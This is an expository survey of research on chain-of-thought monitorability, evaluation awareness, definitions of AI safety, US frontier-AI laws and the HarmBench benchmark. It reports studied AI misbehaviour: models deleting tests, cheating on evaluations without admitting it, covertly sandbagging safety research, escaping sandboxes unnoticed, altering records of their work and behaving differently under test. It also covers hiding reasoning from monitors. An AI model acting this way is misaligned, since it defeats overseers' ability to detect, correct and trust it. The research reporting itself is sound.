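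Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing and writes, "This test is out of date, so I'll remove it." If the agent deletes the test because its training rewarded programs that pass their tests, the stated reason is unfaithful. A reader can still see that the agent is removing a test, so the deletion is monitorable. If an agent recorded its true reasons in a private shorthand, its written reasoning would be faithful, but nobody could monitor the agent by reading it.

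*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, tests simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The paper scores explanations by their *precision*, the share of such predictions that match the model's answers. If a reader predicts ten answers and gets six right, the precision is 0.6. The explanations tested, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had low precision, and the more plausible ones were no more precise.

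*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition it takes from researchers at the AI company OpenAI. The monitor is usually another language model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly, to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. A system that writes no reasoning could still be monitorable under this broader definition.

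### The hint test

Researchers most commonly test faithfulness by inserting a known cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a model multiple-choice questions, then repeat the questions with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. If it switches on 30 questions out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the hint in 6 of those, the score is 6/30, or 20%.

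Turpin, Michael and colleagues made the method well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The biases the researchers tested lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

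Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic repeated the test with six kinds of hint on models that had. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning models do seem to be an improvement on their predecessors. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though that comparison used only hints in which the user suggests an answer.

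The simple count has a flaw. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may switch to B by chance. Researchers can correct for this by asking the same question many times. Suppose a model picks B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. If the hint doesn't make other routes to B more common, it must have influenced at least 40 of those 60 answers. With p₀ and p₁ as the shares of B without and with the hint, the minimum share of B answers that the hint influenced is

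R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

If the reasoning names the hint as an influence in 15 of the 60, the rate of mention, m, is 0.25. The score is

min(1, m / R) = 0.25 / 0.67 ≈ 0.38

A score below 1 means that the model mentions the hint in its reasoning less often than the hint must have affected its answers. The true shortfall may be larger, because the hint could also have influenced some of the 20 answers that the model might have given anyway.

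Bürger and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which 40 answers needed the hint, so the score describes a model's reasoning on average and can't show that a particular text is unfaithful. A loan applicant would learn little from it about whether the reasoning given for her refusal is true. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness about inserted hints from faithfulness in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which cause to look for. Other researchers have instead shortened the reasoning, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the text, but a text can affect the answer and still omit an important cause.

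### Whether oversight needs faithful reasoning

Some researchers think faithfulness is too strict a requirement. A text that mentioned every influence on an answer would have to transcribe the whole computation, and an overseer rarely needs that. For example, an overseer who wants to stop an agent from deleting tests has to notice the deletion, regardless of the agent's reasons for it.

They also doubt that the hint test can show much about dangerous behaviour. Its questions are usually easy enough for the model to answer without written reasoning, so any reasoning it writes can be a rationalisation. Serious misconduct might need planning too complex for the model to do without writing it out. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that reasoning can be monitored when a model needs it to reach its answer, and their monitors caught nearly everything in such cases. The same year, Baker and colleagues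 at OpenAI found that monitors reading the reasoning reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks.

OpenAI then set out to measure monitorability directly in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the paper's three kinds of evaluation. In the first, the monitor has to identify an outside influence on the answer, such as a hint; in the second, a step the model took to solve the task; and in the third, a property of the final response. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the main score as sensitivity × specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases containing what the monitor is looking for that it flags, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its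 specificity is 0.

Bürger and colleagues challenge the claim that if a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can be monitored. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so it could not have decided beforehand and justified the choice afterwards. Then they removed one fact at a time from the descriptions and ran the model at least 1,000 times on each version.

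The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an attribute labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never named either as a factor in its reasoning. To test whether these facts had bypassed the written reasoning and affected only the final answer, the team took reasoning the model had written without the fact, inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer, and measured the change. The change was only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other attribute. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning without being stated there, perhaps as a slight bias at many steps.

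This is strong evidence against the simple rule that reasoning can be monitored whenever it is necessary. It is weaker evidence about elaborate misconduct, since the behaviours were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a behaviour takes enough consecutive steps devoted mainly to it. They also admit that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by naming every attribute as influential, because they do not count false alarms.

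More capable models can also leave harmful behaviour out of their written reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, often without discussing it in their reasoning. In some cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action was cheating and went ahead anyway, so a monitor could have found evidence there.

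OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra resembles a hint test, with the stated purpose of the work as the hint. The company gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in their own safety work. In most of those sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and that the model might just have found the tasks dubious. The missed drop in effort matters for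 oversight under either explanation.

### Monitors differ, and training can change the text

The monitorability of a model's reasoning depends on the monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates an ideal monitor, which uses the text as well as possible, from real monitors with limited abilities. Reasoning can contain all the information needed to detect cheating and still get a low monitorability score with a weak monitor. The score also depends on what the monitor sees. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) computes it separately for monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything.

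Developers can compare models more fairly by using the same monitor for each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's public tests to a new model, Beam, and to GLM-5.3-Flash, with the same frontier model as the monitor. The two models matched on the tests about steps in the reasoning. This supports a comparison between them, but another monitor might miss more or less of what either model does.

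A good monitorability score may also not last. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies and research institutes. They called monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity" and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) summarizes their view that monitorability is fortunate rather than inevitable, and lists several ways developers could lose it. They might train a model against a monitor, accidentally let the reasoning influence the grades used in training, or move more of the computation out of written language. The paper adds that rewards that do not match what developers want can also degrade monitorability.

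One warning sign is *controllability*, a model's ability to change how it writes its reasoning when instructed. In March 2026, Shivam reported in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that OpenAI and several universities had tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models followed the instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases, which was reassuring. Newer models follow such instructions much more often. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

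A model that can control its reasoning on request may not do so unprompted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared this ability, called controllability, with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and monitoring test the researchers used. Evidence of controllability is therefore a reason to test monitoring again, but it is a poor substitute for that test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish measurements for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, using the best method available at the time. These measurements would be useful wherever a company's risk assessment relies on monitoring.

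### The UK findings of December 2026

AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to become harder. On 2 December it published results from its pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best result. This matters for the argument from necessity because the harder the tasks a model can do silently, the fewer tasks require it to write anything a monitor could read.

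AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't measure how often models do this without being told to.

Another experiment put models in a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what they can access, with a monitor that checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for previously tested models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

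Because this monitor never saw the reasoning, the result cannot show that written reasoning has become less informative. It does suggest that developers can't rely on monitoring actions alone to make up for any loss. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. OpenAI reported a significant decline in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. It also reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, according to 凤凰网.

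### Models that suspect a test

Monitors can also detect *evaluation awareness*, which is when a model identifies its situation as a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned about whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. This is a problem for safety testing if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, but the percentage alone does not show that it does.

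Anthropic looked for a closer link between evaluation awareness and behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state during audits, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

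OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

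The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When the reasoning correctly described the test as being about respecting warnings, the success rate was 61.3%. When it described the test as being about resisting malicious instructions, the rate was 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong aim moved the results strongly in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the first comparison, in which the researchers could only roughly match tests to real cases.

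These counts miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. The rates may therefore be too low, and a fall in them could mean either that models are less aware of tests or that their reasoning is harder to monitor. Internal measurements like Anthropic's can help tell the two apart. The tests still have some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models, even though it gave a misleading figure for how often either would ignore a warning.

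## Competing definitions of AI safety

Anyone who tests or monitors a model has to decide which harms to look for, and researchers, engineers and legislators make this choice differently.

### Acceptable risk in engineering

Engineers usually call a system safe if it does not create an unacceptable risk of harm. Harm here means damage to human health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this as a dominant definition in industry, and it is reflected in international standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so someone has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) notes that people accept hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but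 only tens from commercial aircraft.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) proposes that a system should avoid losses in every situation its designers have foreseen, a stricter standard than keeping the probability of a loss tolerably low. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits "safety" to unintended harm and treats deliberate attacks as a matter of "security".

A system can be unsafe while doing what its designers intended. A delivery robot that carries out every instruction may still block a fire exit. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) therefore objects to treating alignment with human values as a form of safety. Safety engineering deals with hazards that remain even when a system meets its specification.

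### Uncertainty as well as risk

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety in machine learning as minimising both the risk and the *epistemic uncertainty* of harms. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness.

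Ordinary training does not minimise this kind of uncertainty. It minimises the average loss on m training examples:

R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for an example, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is the penalty for the difference. The average penalty can be low even if the examples include almost none of the dangerous conditions that will arise in use.

One remedy is to choose the model that comes closest to the best achievable result under the least favourable conditions. If θ stands for the unknown conditions and R*(θ) for the lowest risk achievable under them, developers choose h to minimise

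max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R*(θ) ]

Suppose one car's vision system has a risk of 1 on clear days and 9 in fog, while a rival has risks of 3 and 4. The lowest achievable risks are 1 and 3. The first system exceeds these by up to 6 and the rival by at most 2, so this rule selects the rival. An ordinary average would favour the first system if three-quarters of the test data came from clear days.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also recommend interpretable models, because people can find and remove patterns that will not last. In an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, readable rules showed that the model relied partly on contracts that required staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. Like Rudin, Varshney and Alemzadeh do not think post hoc explanations give the same assurance. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives explanation an even larger role.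 It counts a model as unsafe if it makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons, so nobody could establish safety in that sense from the model's outputs alone.

The severity threshold excludes some harms that other researchers would include. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count a biased algorithm showing someone advertisements for worse-paid jobs as a safety issue, because they regard the harm as delayed and hypothetical. They do count harmful errors in loan decisions.

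### Preventing catastrophe

Many researchers use "AI safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophes that advanced systems might cause, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Catastrophic Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that some definitions of this kind leave out lesser harms, such as flattery that reinforces a user's biases, to keep the analysis focused on specific hazards.

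Definitions of catastrophe also vary. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an AI agent's results with two reference values. The *baseline value* is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is typically far lower. Under this definition, a catastrophic agent undoes benefits that earlier human activity produced, whereas an agent that achieves nothing is merely useless.

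### Two systems with the same expected harm

Suppose system A causes 1,000 separate harms of one unit each every year. System B normally causes none, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of one million units. Their expected yearly harm is the same:

- System A: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units
- System B: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units

A regulator might limit catastrophic risk by allowing at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of any harm above 100,000 units. A would meet this limit and B would not. A limit of 100 harmful incidents a year would reverse the result. Under a limit on expected harm, A and B would either both pass or both fail, because their expected harm is equal.

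| Definition of safety | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No unacceptable risk | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |
| Low risk and low uncertainty | No safety issue if one unit is below the severity threshold | Worse than A if its risk is harder to estimate |
| No catastrophe | Safe | Unsafe |
| No loss in any foreseen situation | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A's risk is also easier to estimate from past records than B's. If A's harms occur independently, their yearly number will typically vary by only about 3%, so one year of records gives a good estimate. B has a 99% chance of going ten years without harming anyone. That chance would still be 90% if its risk were ten times higher, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the risk is the lower one.

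### The argument for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, on which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from developing and deploying AI systems. This defines a field of research rather than a property of systems, so it does not determine whether a particular system is safe. Research on reducing harm from that system would still count as AI safety.

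They argue for it by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They want a concept that explains why typical safety research forms one field and that helps reduce harm. They compare their conception with the Catastrophic Conception and with an Engineering Conception, which limits the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Because the Engineering Conception restricts methods, someone can reject it and still define a safe system as one with acceptable risk.

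On the first test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that both rivals exclude central research. A definition based on catastrophe excludes most technical safety work, which studies existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, so separating the two problems hides a common cause. The Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, because engineering methods do not suit that question.

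For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds projects and consults experts according to how much they can reduce harm. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering work. They expect both restrictions to leave out useful projects and people. They add that the restriction to catastrophic harm favours researchers who already frame their experiments in terms of future systems, and lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

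One objection is that the first community might neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still receive priority if it reduced harm more than other work, though they suspect it does not.

This reply assumes that the community can recognise what reduces harm most. Suppose one project prevents 100 of A's harms each year, and another reduces B's yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250. The second project prevents twice as much expected harm, but decades might pass before anyone could tell from B's record that it had worked. Funders who reward measurable results would choose the first. A broad definition permits work on catastrophe but does not protect it from this bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that an advantage of research on existing systems is that its results are easier to assess.

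### The argument for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, says that preventing extinction and making banks' AI systems give fair loans need different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently" (interviewed in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He also guesses that some researchers on bias want a broader definition to undermine work on preventing extinction, but the article offers no evidence of this motive.

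In a related argument, Albergotti says the US workplace safety agency, which protects people from physical harm, would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti also fears that disputes over content moderation could turn people against efforts to prevent AI-assisted weapons.

Subjects can have separate names and still belong to one field, as cancer and heart disease do in medicine, where each has its own specialists. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini extend their argument to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky is not only about terminology. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions have a shared cause, which is a good reason for researchers to share technical methods, but it does not show that every harm requires the same expertise. For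 example, the lawyers who established what Dun & Bradstreet owed CK would be little help in testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

The Safety Conception may exclude counterfactual explanations given to people affected by a decision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that these explanations, unlike most mechanistic interpretability research, do not necessarily aim to reduce future harm. Yudkowsky's demand for precision is most persuasive when applied to claims about particular systems. For example, a company that calls its model safe tells the public very little unless it says which harms it means.

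### How the word has widened

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of "safety" has expanded, without judging whether this is an improvement. They use *concept creep*, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. In horizontal creep, a concept comes to cover new kinds of things, and in vertical creep, milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It expanded horizontally to include adults at work and behaviour online, and vertically to include acts that are unintentional or happen only once.

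Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety and find that AI safety has expanded horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustices such as biased hiring. It has also expanded vertically, from covering severe psychological injury to everyday emotional wellbeing. They attribute this largely to the technology, since chatbots and recommendation systems can affect people's moods on a scale that older machines could not.

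A wider definition of AI safety can encourage developers to consider more harms and to state which ones they have addressed, but it can also overload the field and divide its members. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

The study relies on chosen examples and does not measure how often people used each meaning over time. It also compares general safety engineering with AI safety, so some of what it describes is a difference between fields. Varshney and Alemzadeh's 2016 paper complicates the study's account because it began with an engineering definition but already proposed a safety factor for fairness. This factor would limit the risk of harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the risk to everyone else.

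Which concerns count as additions to AI safety depends on the original definition. Albergotti reports that for most of the preceding decade, "AI safety" was a term used by a small group concerned with catastrophe, which would make bias a later addition. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies in the same article that the founding work always used a broad definition and that the UK's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli count both bias and extinction as additions. Including extinction is odd, since death is the most basic harm to human health, but they point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency.

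### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California and New York have written a narrow definition of catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to either of these outcomes:

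- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- "more than one billion dollars" in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
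- evades the control of its developer or user

New York first chose different thresholds. The original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition almost word for word. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

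| | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

An earlier draft of SB 53 also set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. Federal legislators have since borrowed the lower figure in a June 2026 discussion draft, which used 50 people or $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state laws but had not had a committee hearing by mid-September, according to Saxena's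 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Both laws require the harm from a catastrophic risk to come from "a single incident." If each unit of harm in the earlier example were a death, system A would kill 1,000 people a year without posing a catastrophic risk, because they would die in separate incidents. Both laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, however many people it harms.

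Developers must report some smaller events, however. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control over a frontier model that injures even one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

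Falling below these thresholds does not make a model safe in any wider sense. Wang (2024) made this point in *Contesting AI Safety* about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. A model could satisfy that bill but fail the standard in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, or the reverse. SB 53 has a more modest purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but the law does not require the same review of its definition of "catastrophic risk".

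### Models, deployed systems and organisations

"Safe" can describe a model, a deployed system or an organisation's practices, and evidence about one may show little about the others. For example, a language model that converts drug doses between units with 99.9% accuracy would make 1,000 errors in a million conversions. If a hospital pharmacist checked every result and caught 99% of the errors, 10 would reach patients. If a phone app sent the results directly to patients, all 1,000 errors would reach them.

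*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes from this kind of dependence that developers can make a model more reliable but can never design safety into the model alone. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) also holds that context determines whether an AI system is safe. This view is convincing for the dose converter but less so for some of the dangers in SB 53. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon and anyone can download its weights, the developer no longer controls the context. The model's dangerous capability is then evidence about the safety of every system someone might build with it.

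A deployed system can also change without any action by its owner. Many companies build on models that another company maintains, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the supplier may update the model after the owner has assessed the system. If an update reduced the dose converter's accuracy to 99%, the same pharmacist would let 100 errors through instead of 10.

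An organisation's practice includes how it tests models, decides whether to release them and responds to incidents. SB 53 treats this practice separately from the model. Developers must publish a report for each new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk in general. Practice and model can differ in safety, since a company can release a dangerous model despite following its framework, if the framework is badly designed, or a harmless one despite being careless. Under New York's act, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, even if its model has harmed nobody.

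## HarmBench and whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Companies often support claims about a model's safety with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models will help with harmful requests.

### What HarmBench asks and how it scores the answers

HarmBench contains 510 "behaviours", tasks that break laws or widely held norms, and 400 of them use only text. Of these, 200 are direct requests, such as one for a program that secretly records what someone types. Another 100 include context, such as a voter's profile accompanying a request for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. The last 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

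Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench mainly to compare methods of *red teaming*, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An attack turns a behaviour y into N prompts, x₁ to x_N. The model f answers each one, and a classifier c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

If an attack rewrites one request in ten ways and the model complies with three of them, the rate is 30%.

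HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success for the attacker, even if the malicious program the model writes would not run. Otherwise, a model could look safe because it was bad at programming. On copyright tasks, however, the attacker succeeds only if the model reproduces the text. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its resistance to attack within families of related models, except that the largest models did worse on copyright. They suspect that smaller models could not reproduce the texts.

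### One number from five benchmarks

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, included HarmBench in a public ranking run by Stanford University. The ranking has four other parts:

- BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that invite social stereotypes.
- SimpleSafetyTests makes 100 blunt and obviously dangerous requests.
- AnthropicRedTeam uses prompts that people and programs wrote to provoke harmful answers.
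- XSTest also checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

HELM Safety scores a model on BBQ by its share of correct answers. For the other four benchmarks, two language models rate each response, and HELM Safety averages their ratings. It then takes the mean of the five benchmark scores.

This mean can hide large differences. Suppose model A scores 0.95 on BBQ and 0.50 on HarmBench, model B scores 0.60 and 0.85, and both score 0.98 on every other benchmark. Both average 0.88, although A complies with far more harmful requests and B gives far more wrong answers to BBQ's questions about stereotypes.

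The ranking uses HarmBench's requests without an attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues used prompts altered by an automated attack, the HarmBench scores of nine models fell by 26% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.98 to 0.88 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.63 to 0.28. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe because it does not cover every risk.

### Two conditions for a valid test

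Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such an attribute a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two co-authors proposed a strict definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if

1. the attribute exists, and
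2. differences in the attribute cause differences in the test results.

A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability, since both increase with age. But measuring feet is not a valid reading test, because reading ability exists but has no effect on shoe size.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity more loosely than Borsboom does, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. This definition suits a benchmark that measures something real but does so poorly. Borsboom's is better for finding out whether there is a single thing to measure.

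### The search for "harmful refusal"

Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied Borsboom's first condition to HELM Safety in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026). They looked for *harmful refusal*, their term for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests. The creators of HELM Safety never said they were measuring exactly this, but it is a reasonable candidate because developers deliberately train models to refuse, so the tendency could exist and affect the scores.

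Stewart and colleagues used published results for 81 models. Four of the five benchmarks might measure harmful refusal, but three of these were saturated, and their average pass rates of 92% to 94% left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. The researchers kept 398 of its 400 text items and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top score.

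Their first test asked whether one number per model could explain which items it passed. Some items are harder than others, so uneven results do not by themselves show that a benchmark measures several things. *Item response theory* allows for this. In a standard version, the probability that model i passes item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing one of difficulty 2.

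Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several such formulas to the rest, and used log-loss to measure how well each predicted the hidden ones. Lower log-loss is better. The last column converts log-loss into the probability that a formula typically gave to the actual outcome.

| What each model gets | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One number (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
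| Three numbers: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven numbers, one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Using three numbers worked better than using one in all five random divisions of the data. Models' results on direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79, but their results on copyright requests had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues convincingly explain these weaker correlations by arguing that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training.

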